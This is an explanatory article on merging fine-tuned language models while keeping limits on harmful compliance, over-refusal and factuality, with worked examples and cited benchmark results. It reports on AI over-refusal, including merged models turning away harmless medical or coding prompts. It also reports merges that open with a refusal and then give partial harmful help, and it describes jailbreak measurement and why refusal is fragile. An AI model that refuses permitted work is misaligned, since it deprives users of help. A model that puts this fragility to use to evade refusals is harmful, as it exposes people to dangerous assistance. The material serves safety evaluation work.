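# Merging language models under hard constraints on safety, refusal and factuality

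## How models are merged and what a merge can damage

Model merging combines two or more fine-tuned copies of one language model into a single model by arithmetic on their weights, with no further training. The weights are the numbers, billions of them in most current models, that determine how a model turns input text into output text. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training on narrower material, such as medical questions or Python programs, and it changes the weights slightly. The merged model is the same size as one fine-tuned copy and takes the same amount of compute to run.

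People usually merge models to combine their skills, but the weights also hold other learned behaviour. A chat model has learned to refuse requests for help with serious harm, to answer harmless requests even when they sound alarming, to resist users who try to trick it and, up to a point, to avoid stating falsehoods. Arithmetic on the weights can weaken any of these behaviours, or strengthen refusal so much that the model declines ordinary questions. Merging under hard constraints means setting a fixed limit on each of these failures that applies however much the merge improves the model's skills.

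The base model is the common starting model, and the source models are the fine-tuned copies that go into the merge.

### Why people merge, and since when

People merge models mainly to reuse existing ones. Crisostomi estimates in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (2026) that roughly 30% of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, came directly from merging. Merging doesn't require the models' training data, which people who merge public models often can't access. It may not require a graphics processor either. MergeKit, an open-source library described in *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana et al., 2024), loads only the piece of each model it is working on, so it can run on a laptop with little memory.

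Merging also lets teams work separately. If one team fine-tunes a model for code and another fine-tunes it for Japanese, the merged model may be able to code in Japanese. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) that organisations often accumulate dozens of fine-tuned versions of the same model. Merging could make use of those that would otherwise go unused. Some developers also merge a fine-tuned model back into its own base to recover general skills lost during fine-tuning.

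The modern practice goes back to *Model soups* (2022), in which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues averaged the weights of 72 copies of an image-recognition model, all fine-tuned for the same task with different training settings. The usual procedure was to keep only the best copy. The plain average of all 72 scored 79.97% on the ImageNet test, slightly below the best single copy at 80.38%. A "greedy" average scored 81.03%. It went through the copies from best to worst and kept each one only if adding it did not lower accuracy on held-out images.

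*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022; presented at ICLR 2023) extended the idea to models fine-tuned for different tasks. Two refinements, TIES and DARE, followed within the year, and most merging software now includes them.

### The task vector

Subtract the base model's weights from a source model's weights, number by number, and the result is that source model's task vector:

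τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

Here θ₀ are the base weights and θᵢ are the weights of source model i. The task vector, θᵢ − θ₀, has one entry for each model parameter and contains every change fine-tuning made to the weights. Adding it to the base weights recovers the source model.

Ilharco and colleagues spent most of their paper testing whether a difference between two sets of weights behaves like a portable skill. They fine-tuned an image model on eight recognition tasks and added the task vectors in pairs. On average, the merged models kept 98.9% of the accuracy of two separate specialists. With all eight task vectors added, the best merge kept 91.2%. One likely reason is that the task vectors were nearly at right angles to one another, so moving along one hardly moved the model along the others.

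Task vectors carried behaviour as well as skills. The same team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of fluency. This is also a risk when merging models, because a task vector carries whatever its fine-tuning changed, including changes to refusals that nobody intended or measured.

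Nearly all the methods in common use fit one formula:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁·τ̃₁ + λ₂·τ̃₂ + … + λₙ·τ̃ₙ

Each λ is a merge coefficient, the number that sets how heavily one source model is weighted. The tilde marks a processed task vector, which is τᵢ after the merge method has trimmed, thinned or otherwise edited it. A merge method consists of a rule for editing the task vectors and a rule for setting the coefficients.

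The formula only makes sense if the number at each position does the same job in every model. So the architectures have to match, or the lists of numbers differ in length and don't line up. The models also need a common base, because the order of the neurons, the network's computing units, is arbitrary within a layer. Swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing connections doesn't change what the network computes. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the number of such equivalent arrangements as (n!)^L for a network with L hidden layers of n neurons each. Two networks trained from scratch settle on different arrangements, so averaging them mixes neurons that do unrelated jobs. Fine-tuned copies of one base keep the base's arrangement.

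They also stay close to each other, and closeness gives a guarantee of sorts. Song and Zheng cite a standard bound for the average of two models A and B:

loss(average) − ½·[loss(A) + loss(B)] ≤ (K/8)·‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

The loss is the error that training tries to reduce, K limits how sharply the loss can curve, and the last factor is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. Halving the distance cuts the worst-case damage to a quarter. But the guarantee covers only one kind of loss at a time, and it compares the merge's loss with the mean loss of its sources. If source model A refuses well and source model B no longer does, a merge that refuses half as well as A can still satisfy the bound.

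### The merge methods, worked on four weights

Suppose a model has only four weights. Source model A has learned to code and source model B has had extra safety training. Their task vectors, in ten-thousandths, are

τ_A = (8, 1, −6, 2) and τ_B = (2, −4, 4, 1).

Both fine-tunings raised the first weight. They disagree about the third, which A lowered by 6 and B raised by 4.

Linear averaging takes the mean of the source models' weights. If the coefficients add up to 1, this is the same as adding the task vectors to the base with those coefficients, because the models all share the same base. With coefficients of one half each, the change to the base is (5, −1.5, −1, 1.5). At the third weight, two large changes in opposite directions have almost cancelled, so the merged model has lost what A and B each learned there.

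Task arithmetic does not require the coefficients to add up to 1. With both set to 1, the toy merge becomes (10, −3, −2, 3), which is twice the linear average. Ilharco and colleagues chose the coefficient by testing values on held-out data, and they recommended 0.4 for users without such data.

SLERP, short for spherical linear interpolation, joins two models along an arc instead of a straight line. The straight line between two vectors of equal length passes closer to the origin than either end does, so a plain average comes out shorter than its sources, and some practitioners suspect that this shrinkage harms the model. If Ω is the angle between the two sets of weights and t runs from 0 to 1, SLERP computes

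[sin((1−t)Ω)/sin Ω]·θ_A + [sin(tΩ)/sin Ω]·θ_B.

SLERP takes only two models at a time. It also differs very little from linear averaging when the angle between the models is small, as it usually is for fine-tuned copies of one base. At one degree, a halfway merge multiplies each model's weights by 0.50002 instead of 0.5. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between their fine-tuned models and the base and found it was less than one degree in every layer. MergeKit treats vectors that close together as parallel and falls back to linear averaging, so their SLERP and linear merges were nearly the same model.

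TIES deals with the cancellation at the third weight. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, named it after its steps: trim, elect sign, merge. Trimming keeps the largest entries of each task vector, by absolute size, and sets the rest to zero. Their default keeps the top 20%, because in their tests a model with only those changes performed about as well as one with all of them. The toy example keeps the top half:

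A becomes (8, 0, −6, 0) and B becomes (0, −4, 4, 0).

TIES next elects a sign for each weight by adding up the surviving entries and taking the sign of the sum. At the third weight, −6 + 4 = −2, so the elected sign is negative. TIES then averages only the nonzero entries that have the elected sign at each weight. The result is (8, −4, −6, 0), which a final coefficient λ (1 by default) can scale. The merge keeps source model A's full change at the third weight and drops B's. If that weight mattered for refusals, the merge has discarded the safety training's change there because it was smaller than A's.

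Two merges labelled TIES may compute that last average differently. Yadav and colleagues divide by the number of source models that agree, while Hitit and colleagues' formula divides by the number of all source models. On the toy pair, the second version gives (4, −2, −3, 0), half the size of the first.

DARE, introduced in *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), randomly drops each entry of a task vector, independently and with probability p, and multiplies the remaining entries by 1/(1−p). With p = 1/2, the remaining entries double. One possible draw leaves A with (16, 0, 0, 4) and B with (0, −8, 8, 0), which average to (8, −4, 4, 2). Another leaves A with (0, 2, −12, 0) and B with (4, −8, 0, 0), which average to (2, −3, −6, 0).

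| Change to the base (ten-thousandths) | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model A | 8 | 1 | −6 | 2 |
| Source model B | 2 | −4 | 4 | 1 |
| Linear averaging | 5 | −1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Task arithmetic, coefficients of 1 | 10 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| TIES, top half kept | 8 | −4 | −6 | 0 |
| DARE with averaging, one draw | 8 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| DARE with averaging, another draw | 2 | −3 | −6 | 0 |

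DARE works because its result, averaged over all possible draws, is exactly the linear average. A neuron adds up thousands of weighted inputs, and the rescaling preserves the expected value of the sum. Yu and colleagues could drop 90% and sometimes 99% of the entries with little loss of skill, whereas dropping 30 or 40% without the rescaling did noticeable harm. Their argument concerns expected values and assumes the changes to the weights are small. Ordinary fine-tuning moved most weights by less than 0.002. After continued pretraining, a much longer round of training, changes reached about 0.03 and DARE no longer worked.

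Merging methods can also be combined. The documentation of PaddlePaddle, a deep-learning toolkit, describes each method as two steps, one that removes some of the entries in the task vectors and one that merges the vectors. DARE-TIES, for example, drops entries at random and then merges the vectors using the sign election.

The more elaborate methods do not reliably outperform simpler ones. Goddard and colleagues merged Meditron-7B, a medical model, with the chat version of Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the chat model scored 46.4%. The merged model scored 48.4% with linear interpolation, 48.0% with SLERP, 45.0% with TIES and 41.2% with DARE-TIES. *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals* (2025) rates DARE-TIES among the strongest methods in general, but notes that linear averaging can beat it in some configurations.

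The largest of these comparisons, by Hitit and colleagues, used four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, twelve public fine-tuned versions of each, and sixteen standard benchmarks. Of the six methods they tried, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base and every source model, and its average gain was generally under one percentage point. TIES stayed close to the base, partly because they ran it with a coefficient of 0.1 in addition to dividing by the number of models, but they had picked those settings because they worked best. The usual gain from merging arbitrary public models is therefore small, and it has to be weighed against a possible loss of safety, though neither comparison measured refusals.

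### The behaviours at stake and how to measure them

Harmful compliance is the plainest failure: somebody asks for help with a cyberattack or a weapon, and the model helps. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510 behaviours that most people would not want a public model to show, 400 of them in text alone and 110 involving images. A classifier, itself a program, reads each answer and returns 1 if the model did the harmful thing and 0 if it did not. The mean of those values is the attack success rate:

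ASR = (1/N)·Σ c(answerᵢ, behaviour)

A rate of 20% means that the model complied in one test case in five, so lower is better. The same team documented two of the ways this measurement can go wrong. In older evaluations that searched the answer for set phrases, changing the maximum length of the answer could change the rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Many earlier classifiers also failed on answers that open with a refusal and then comply.

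Jailbreak robustness is the same measurement under attack. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get a harmful request past the model's refusals, for example by wrapping it in a role play. Attacks differ so much in strength that a success rate means little unless the attack is named. Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods against 33 models and defences. No attack worked against all of them, no defence stopped every attack, and larger models were no more robust than small ones. A rate measured with fixed prompts is only preliminary. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) tests merged models more strictly, using adaptive attacks that adjust to the model under test.

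Over-refusal is the opposite error, which *OR-Bench* (2024) defines as refusing to give a helpful response when a safe and plausible answer is possible. For *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe questions that use the vocabulary of unsafe ones, such as how to kill weeds in a garden, and 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible. The score on the safe half is the share of questions refused, with full and partial refusals counted separately. Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt, the standing instructions its developer supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. An early Mistral model refused almost none of them, but it also complied with more unsafe requests than any other model tested. Either half of XSTest is close to useless alone, since a model that answers everything, for example, gets a perfect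 score on the safe half.

Today a language model usually grades the responses. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses a 962-prompt subset of OR-Bench and 214 safe prompts from XSTest. A judge model labels each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, and the paper reports the combined share of direct and indirect refusals.

How much over-refusal a test finds depends heavily on its prompts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that three open-weight models refused between 2.3% and 4.3% of 100,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and a few of those refusals may have been justified. Rates can be much higher on biology research prompts. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the time on prompts rated benign, though it used only twelve such prompts, asked five times each. A merge intended for a biology laboratory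 could pass a test on everyday chat and still refuse too many research prompts to be useful.

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the classic over-refusal suites are close to saturated for the frontier models it tested, so a good score on them distinguishes models less than it used to. It also reports that some refusals come from a provider's filter rather than the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, the difficult part of OR-Bench, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Claude Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the filter accounted for nearly three quarters of the total. Merging changes a model's weights but not the filter, so a comparison before and after a merge has to count only the refusals the model writes.

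Refusal quality depends on which requests a model refuses and what it tells the user, as well as how often it refuses. The two halves of XSTest together give a rough measure of whether a model refuses the right requests. CARES gives a finer measure, using over 18,000 medical prompts graded from 0 to 3 for harmfulness. A model's score is how often it names the right grade. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason they give. Most of the models it tested mainly gave ethical reasons. Three older models mostly gave no reason, including GPT-4o, with 92% bare refusals, and Llama 3.1 8B, with 77%. A refusal rate alone would not show whether a merge had replaced explained refusals with bare ones.

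The purpose of a merge is a helpful model, and the tests of helpfulness vary with the intended use. Yu and colleagues tested general instruction following with AlpacaEval, which reports a win rate, the share of answers that a judge prefers to those of a reference model. They tested arithmetic word problems with GSM8K, counting correct final answers, and code with MBPP, where an answer counts if the program passes its tests. Hitit and colleagues included GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two harder question sets. Higher scores are better on all of these. Over-refusal also lowers the scores, but only to the extent that a test contains questions an overcautious model would refuse, and arithmetic problem sets contain hardly any.

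Factuality is whether a model's claims are true. TruthfulQA, one of the sixteen benchmarks that Hitit and colleagues ran, includes popular misconceptions among its answer choices and measures how often the model picks the true answer. SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, asks short factual questions and sorts the answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. The hallucination rate, which is how often a model asserts something false, depends on the denominator. If a model gets 50 out of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 40, it was wrong on 10% of all questions, 17% of those it attempted, and 20% of those it did not get right. All three rates are in use under similar names, so anyone setting a limit on hallucination has to specify the denominator.

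### Why refusal is easily disturbed

Of these behaviours, refusal depends on the least of the model. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it, so an answer that opens with an apology or a cheerful yes tends to continue the same way. Research reviewed in *When Skills Meet Safety* traces much of the fragility of safety training to shallow alignment, in which refusal depends mainly on the first few tokens of the answer. Other work in the same review found that refusal depends on roughly a single direction among the thousands available in the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while reading a prompt. Even fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can degrade refusal.

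None of the merge methods above accounts for this. TIES keeps large changes, DARE keeps random ones, and averaging shrinks all changes equally. *When Skills Meet Safety* also criticizes such methods for aiming to retain task skills and reduce interference without including a term for alignment. The research on shallowness explains why a small change in the weights might break refusals, but it does not by itself predict that a given merge will, because a direction in the activations is not a particular set of weights.

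A merge can make a model more likely to help with harmful requests or to refuse harmless ones. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes naive merges that opened with a shallow refusal and then offered strategies or partial procedures, the same pattern that fooled the older classifiers. Some naive merges also refused harmless prompts about basic medical triage or ways to speed up a program. They had picked up the caution of the safety-trained source model without the full competence of the other one.

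Choudhary and colleagues give the clearest numbers for the second kind of damage. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google. They trained one on CARES to grade how harmful a medical prompt is, and the other on WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 examples, to refuse jailbreaks. Then they merged the two in equal parts with each of four methods.

| Model | Harm grading correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
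|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Source model trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Source model trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear averaging | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

Refusal survived every merge. The ability to tell degrees of harm apart survived none of them; with four grades, guessing would score 25%. And all four merges turned away between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, against 7% for the base model. Anyone who looked only at the column of refused jailbreaks would have called every one of these merges a success. (The 0.8% for the grading model is less alarming than it looks. That column counts refusals, and a model trained to answer with a grade has presumably given a grade, which is neither a refusal nor help.)

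The two task vectors were almost exactly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, so they did not oppose each other overall. But layer by layer, the refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector. Its sign therefore prevailed in 73.5% of the sign conflicts, for the same reason that −6 prevailed over 4 in the toy example. If a task vector for coding were much longer than one for safety, the same arithmetic would presumably favour coding, although this experiment did not test that.

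To check the explanation, Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusing model on only 9,000 examples, as many as the grading model had seen, and repeated the merges. Harm grading stayed below chance under every method. DARE-TIES, which had refused the most jailbreaks of the four methods, now refused the fewest, at 29.2%, about the same as the base model before any safety training. The test is imperfect because the retrained model also refused fewer jailbreaks on its own (77%), and because it covers only one pair of very small models, merged with equal coefficients.

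## Stating the requirements: hard constraints or one weighted score

To decide whether any of the Gemma merges is acceptable, a developer can add up the test results, set a limit on each, or rank the requirements in order of importance. These methods can lead to different choices from the same results, and setting limits can rule out every model.

### Three ways to state the problem

In the formulas below, x stands for everything the developer chooses in a merge, which includes the merge method, its settings and the merge coefficients. Each x produces one merged model. Testing that model gives a helpfulness score H(x) and a score for each other requirement, S₁(x), S₂(x) and so on, such as the share of jailbreaks refused or of harmless prompts answered. Higher scores are always better, so an attack success rate of 20% is recorded as 80% resistance.

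A weighted score multiplies each result by an importance and adds up:

maximise w₀·H(x) + w₁·S₁(x) + … + wₖ·Sₖ(x)

Mathematicians call combining several requirements into one weighted score "scalarisation". Researchers often rank merge methods by a plain average, which gives every score equal weight. *CoMerge* (2026), for example, compares methods by their average normalised score, where 1 is roughly the level of a specialist model. Task arithmetic had the highest average of the methods that need no data, at 0.954, but it scored only 0.869 on following instructions.

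Importance weights and merge coefficients are different, though some methods treat them as the same. In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe methods that use the user's importance weights directly as merge coefficients, so a user who puts 70% of the importance on safety gets a coefficient of 0.7 for the safety model. They argue that this does not give the best available model. The Gemma merges used equal coefficients but kept most of one source model's refusals and almost none of the other's harm grading.

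The second formulation keeps one measure to maximise and gives every other measure a limit:

maximise H(x) subject to S₁(x) ≥ L₁, …, Sₖ(x) ≥ Lₖ

This is the epsilon-constraint form, named after the Greek letter used for the limit. A merge that meets every limit is feasible, and only feasible merges are compared on helpfulness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues for the same form for controlling a model's answers as it writes them. The argument comes from Herbert Simon's work on satisficing, which means pursuing one main goal and accepting "good enough" on the rest.

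The third formulation ranks the requirements. Its strict version, lexicographic ordering, keeps the merges with the highest S₁, then among those keeps the ones with the highest S₂, and uses helpfulness only to break any remaining ties. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes moral requirements ranked this way. Under such a ranking, a robot may refuse to take the car to fetch a coffee because doing so would break a higher-ranked rule against killing.

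Strict ordering is of little use with measured percentages, because two merges hardly ever tie and the top requirement almost always decides the ranking alone. In the Gemma results, the source model trained to refuse ranks first on jailbreaks refused, but it also refused 26% of harmless prompts. *SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) avoids this problem by setting a threshold for the top requirement. Training improves the model's helpfulness only after the model is safe or honest enough.

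With thresholds, ranking gives the same answer as the constraint form whenever some merge meets every limit. When none does, the two differ because the ranking determines which requirement to relax. Huang and colleagues note that exact ordered optimisation is infeasible when training a large network, so they approximate it with pairs of answers in which the safer answer is preferred and helpfulness breaks ties. Ranking a few hundred tested merges is much easier, since a spreadsheet can sort them. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), which develops a theory of lexicographic goals, concedes that this approach suits only goals nobody would trade off, and that such cases may be uncommon in practice.

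A developer can also search for a set of merges first and decide between them later. Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*. They search for the Pareto front, which contains every merge for which no other merge does at least as well on all measures and better on at least one. They measured instruction following, mathematics and code, but their formulation could just as easily include a refusal rate. Someone still has to choose one merge from the front, using weights, limits or a ranking.

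### Limits, penalties and multipliers

A hard constraint cannot be bought off. A soft penalty can, because it puts a price on breaking the limit:

maximise H(x) − c·max(0, L − S(x))

The penalty is zero while the merge meets the limit and grows by c for every point it falls short. Suppose the limit is 75% of jailbreaks refused, c is 2, and the total is the helpfulness score minus the penalty. A merge that refuses 75% and scores 50 on helpfulness has a total of 50. Another that refuses 74% and scores 53 has a total of 51, so it ranks higher despite breaking the limit. With a larger c, a merge needs a bigger gain in helpfulness to make up for each point it falls short, but it can still rank higher while breaking the limit. *AlignMerge* sets a soft budget of this kind on lost alignment.

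Much of deep learning uses a looser approach, a penalty with no limit. The developer maximises H(x) + c·S(x) for some fixed c, which is a weighted score. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against this for non-negotiable requirements. They do not object to classical penalties that penalise only violations of a limit.

One of their complaints is that c sets only the rate at which safety is traded against other goals, so nobody can tell from c how safe the model will be. In one experiment, they trained a classifier that had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more.

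A Lagrange multiplier is a penalty coefficient that the algorithm adjusts as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(L − S(x)))

The multiplier λ rises while the model breaks the limit and falls while the model is within it, with step size η. Ramirez and colleagues used the same 20 values as step sizes, and 15 of them gave results within one percentage point of the 70% target. The resulting classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the one trained with the fixed penalty that came closest to the target.

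The case for multipliers is weaker in merging than in training. Ramirez and colleagues stress that trial and error can take many training runs. In one of their examples, a fixed penalty needed seven runs to reach a target that a constrained method can reach in one. A trial merge needs only some arithmetic and a round of tests, with no training. After testing, a developer can enforce a hard constraint by discarding every merge that breaks a limit and choosing the most helpful of the rest.

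Their argument about accountability applies fully to merging. Anyone can check whether a model meets a limit of 80%, and lowering that limit to 75% visibly changes the requirement. Lowering a weight from 0.5 to 0.4 also relaxes the requirement, but it looks like routine tuning.

### Where a weighted score cannot reach

Some merges on the Pareto front never get the highest weighted score, whatever the weights. In a hypothetical example, merge A refuses 95% of jailbreaks and scores 40 on helpfulness, merge B refuses 80% and scores 50, and merge C refuses 45% and scores 90. All three are on the front because none beats another on both measures.

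| Weight on safety | Merge A (95, 40) | Merge B (80, 50) | Merge C (45, 90) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 56.5 | 59.0 | 76.5 | C |
| 0.5 | 67.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 | A and C tie |
| 0.7 | 78.5 | 71.0 | 58.5 | A |

B never gets the highest weighted score, whatever the weight on safety, because it beats A only if that weight is below 0.4 and beats C only if it is above 0.53. A hard constraint can select B. If the merge must refuse at least 75% of jailbreaks, C fails, and B is more helpful than A.

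On a plot of the merges with safety on one axis and helpfulness on the other, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line. Maximising the score means sliding that line outwards until it touches the last merge. B lies behind the straight line from A to C, so the sliding line always reaches A or C last, and maximising the score never selects B. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025), a statistics paper with the same problem, explains that a straight line cannot be tangent to a part of the front that curves inwards.

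Researchers have also observed this during optimisation. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) ran the weighted-score method 100 times on an artificial problem with an inward-curving front, and every run ended at one of the extremes.

In an example from Ramirez and colleagues that can be checked by hand, the goal is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6, where sin x is exactly 0.5 and cos x is about 0.87. Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty changes the goal to minimising cos x + c·sin x. If c is below 1, the minimum is at x = π/2, where sin x is 1, double the limit. If c is above 1, the minimum is at x = 0, where sin x is 0 and cos x has risen to 1. No value of c gives π/6. A multiplier that is adjusted during the optimisation does find π/6, but only with damping, because the undamped method never converges on this problem.

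The failure comes from adding the measures together, and other single scores avoid it. *Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) contrasts weighted sums with Chebyshev scalarisation, which can reach every part of the front. Chebyshev scalarisation scores each merge by its largest shortfall from a target. With a target of 100 on both measures and equal weights, the largest shortfall is 60 for A, 50 for B and 55 for C, so B wins.

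It is less clear how often real fronts have dents. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) proves that weighted sums can miss part of the front even for simple networks with two linear layers. It also notes that weighted sums work well in experiments on modern networks, and calls for a theory to explain why. A weighted score therefore may or may not miss the best merge, and a developer can rule out a miss only by mapping the front, which takes much the same work as solving the constrained problem.

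### The Gemma results under different rules

Choudhary and colleagues set no limits, but their results show how much the choice of rule matters. Suppose a developer wants a model that refuses at least 80% of jailbreaks and answers at least 80% of harmless prompts. The next table applies those limits, and a third limit of 50% on harm grading, to the seven models. It also gives the plain mean of the three measures.

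| Model | Plain mean | Jailbreaks refused, limit 80% | Harmless prompts answered, limit 80% | Harm grading correct, limit 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40.6 | 28.7, fails | 92.9, passes | 0.3, fails |
| Source model trained to grade harm | 59.3 | 0.8, fails | 100.0, passes | 77.0, passes |
| Source model trained to refuse | 54.2 | 88.0, passes | 73.8, fails | 0.8, fails |
| Linear averaging | 58.3 | 81.1, passes | 81.0, passes | 12.7, fails |
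| SLERP | 58.2 | 81.2, passes | 80.5, passes | 12.9, fails |
| TIES | 52.4 | 82.2, passes | 74.3, fails | 0.6, fails |
| DARE-TIES | 53.0 | 85.3, passes | 72.9, fails | 0.8, fails |

The plain mean selects the source model trained to grade harm, which is not a chat assistant and refuses 0.8% of jailbreaks. Only linear averaging and SLERP meet both 80% limits, and neither also meets the limit on harm grading.

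With different weights, the weighted score would have selected a suitable model. If refusing jailbreaks and answering harmless prompts each count twice as much as harm grading, linear averaging scores highest, at 67.4, ahead of SLERP at 67.3. But a developer could not have known beforehand from the 1:2:2 ratio that it would select a model that refuses about 81% of jailbreaks.

The Pareto front in these results also has dents. On jailbreaks and harmless prompts alone, six of the seven models are on the front (DARE-TIES is worse than the refusing source model on both). Weighted scores can select only three of the six: the two source models and the linear merge. A developer who required the model to answer at least 90% of harmless prompts and then maximised refusals of jailbreaks would pick the base model, which no weighting selects. But the base model is only half a point behind the line between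 two models that a weighting can select, and measurement error could easily account for that.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the loss of harm grading to the much longer task vector for refusal. Retraining the refusing model on 9,000 examples cut the share of weights that changed by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. But the results under the same limits got worse. No model refused 80% of jailbreaks, since the retrained source model itself refused only 77.0%. TIES came closest of the merges, refusing 69.2% of jailbreaks and answering 79.1% of harmless prompts. Linear averaging and SLERP refused 58.8% and answered 81.9%.

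An empty result here means only that none of the models tested was feasible, so a feasible merge may still exist. Choudhary and colleagues used equal coefficients throughout. They suggest trying other coefficients or scaling the two task vectors to the same length before merging. Either change might produce a merge that meets all three limits.

### Choosing the limits

A limit can be absolute or relative to another model. An absolute limit is suitable for deciding whether to release a model, because instructions for a weapon are no less harmful if the base model would have given them too. A relative limit is suitable for checking that merging has not made things worse, and it is useful when nobody knows what score a model should get on a benchmark.

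Relative limits depend heavily on the model chosen for comparison. All four Gemma merges pass if they must refuse at least as many jailbreaks as the base model, which refuses only 28.7%, but all four fail if they must come within five points of its rate of answering harmless prompts. A limit relative to the best source model is looser when that model is weaker. In the first experiment, "within ten points of the best source model" would have meant refusing 78% of jailbreaks. After the retraining it would have meant 67%, and TIES would have passed with a rate that failed the week before. A developer can avoid this by also setting an absolute minimum.

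Each limit must also specify which requests it covers. A pooled limit applies to the average over all harmful requests, which can hide a serious failure in one category. Suppose a test has 400 harmful requests, 40 of them about biological weapons, and a merge complies with 20 of those 40 and no others. Its attack success rate is 5% overall but 50% on biological weapons. A pooled limit of 5% would accept this merge. Separate limits for each category would catch the failure, and they would also let the developer be stricter about weapons than about rude jokes. However, each category has fewer prompts than the full test, so the measured rates have larger statistical errors.

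Some limits are useful only when paired with another. A limit on hallucination needs a minimum share of correct answers beside it, because a model that answers "I don't know" to every question never states a falsehood. A limit on attack success needs a limit on over-refusal, as with the two halves of XSTest, because a model could otherwise pass by refusing everything. A model can also become more harmless and less helpful at once. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B in the ordinary way, its harmlessness on one test set rose from 8.2 to 9.8 out of 10, while its helpfulness fell from 6.1 to 3.2. Their method raised harmlessness less, to 8.9, with helpfulness at 6.2.

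Helpfulness and safety should be measured on different prompts. In early experiments for *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024) found that a judge model rated safety-trained models as more helpful than people did when the prompts were designed to provoke harm. They switched to 129 benign prompts for helpfulness and 83 provocative ones for safety.

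Often the measured quantity is a score from another model and has no natural limit. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* shows one way to choose a limit. The paper takes answers from a 7-billion-parameter chat model and scores them from −36 to 0 with a reward model, a network trained to rate answers. It divides the scale into six equal bins and uses GPT-4 to judge how many answers in each bin are harmless. Above −12, more than 90% were judged harmless, so the paper suggests −12 as a threshold. This links the threshold to how often answers are harmful. But up to a tenth of the answers that pass could still be harmful, which may be acceptable for mild rudeness and much too high for weapons.

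Where possible, the limit should apply to the model's behaviour rather than to a property of its weights. *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging* (2026) sets an epsilon-constraint on a merge by transferring as much of one model's task vector as possible while keeping the estimated risk to the other model's reasoning below ε. It estimates the risk from the importance and sensitivity of each attention head, the part of a layer that carries information from one token to another. This takes little compute because it doesn't require testing each candidate merge, but a low estimate doesn't guarantee that the merged model will have a low failure rate.

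Choudhary and colleagues found that a merged model can keep many of the attention heads behind a skill and still perform it poorly. They searched for the smallest set of heads each model needed. Every merge still relied on between 49% and 65% of the heads the grading model had relied on, but none graded more than 12.9% of prompts correctly. A requirement on heads retained would therefore have given a misleading picture of how much of the skill remained.

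### A constraint in training, and a merge to set the balance

Constraints entered the training of language models before they entered merging, and one method from 2024 connects the two. Wachi and colleagues call it SACPO, for stepwise alignment for constrained policy optimisation. A policy is a language model seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. SACPO looks for the policy π that solves

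maximise E[r] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) subject to E[g] ≥ b

Here r is a reward for helpful answers, g is a score for safe ones, b is the limit, and E is the average over prompts and answers. The KL term measures how far training has moved the policy from the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The limit is pooled, meaning it applies to the average safety score, so very safe answers can make up for a few dangerous ones.

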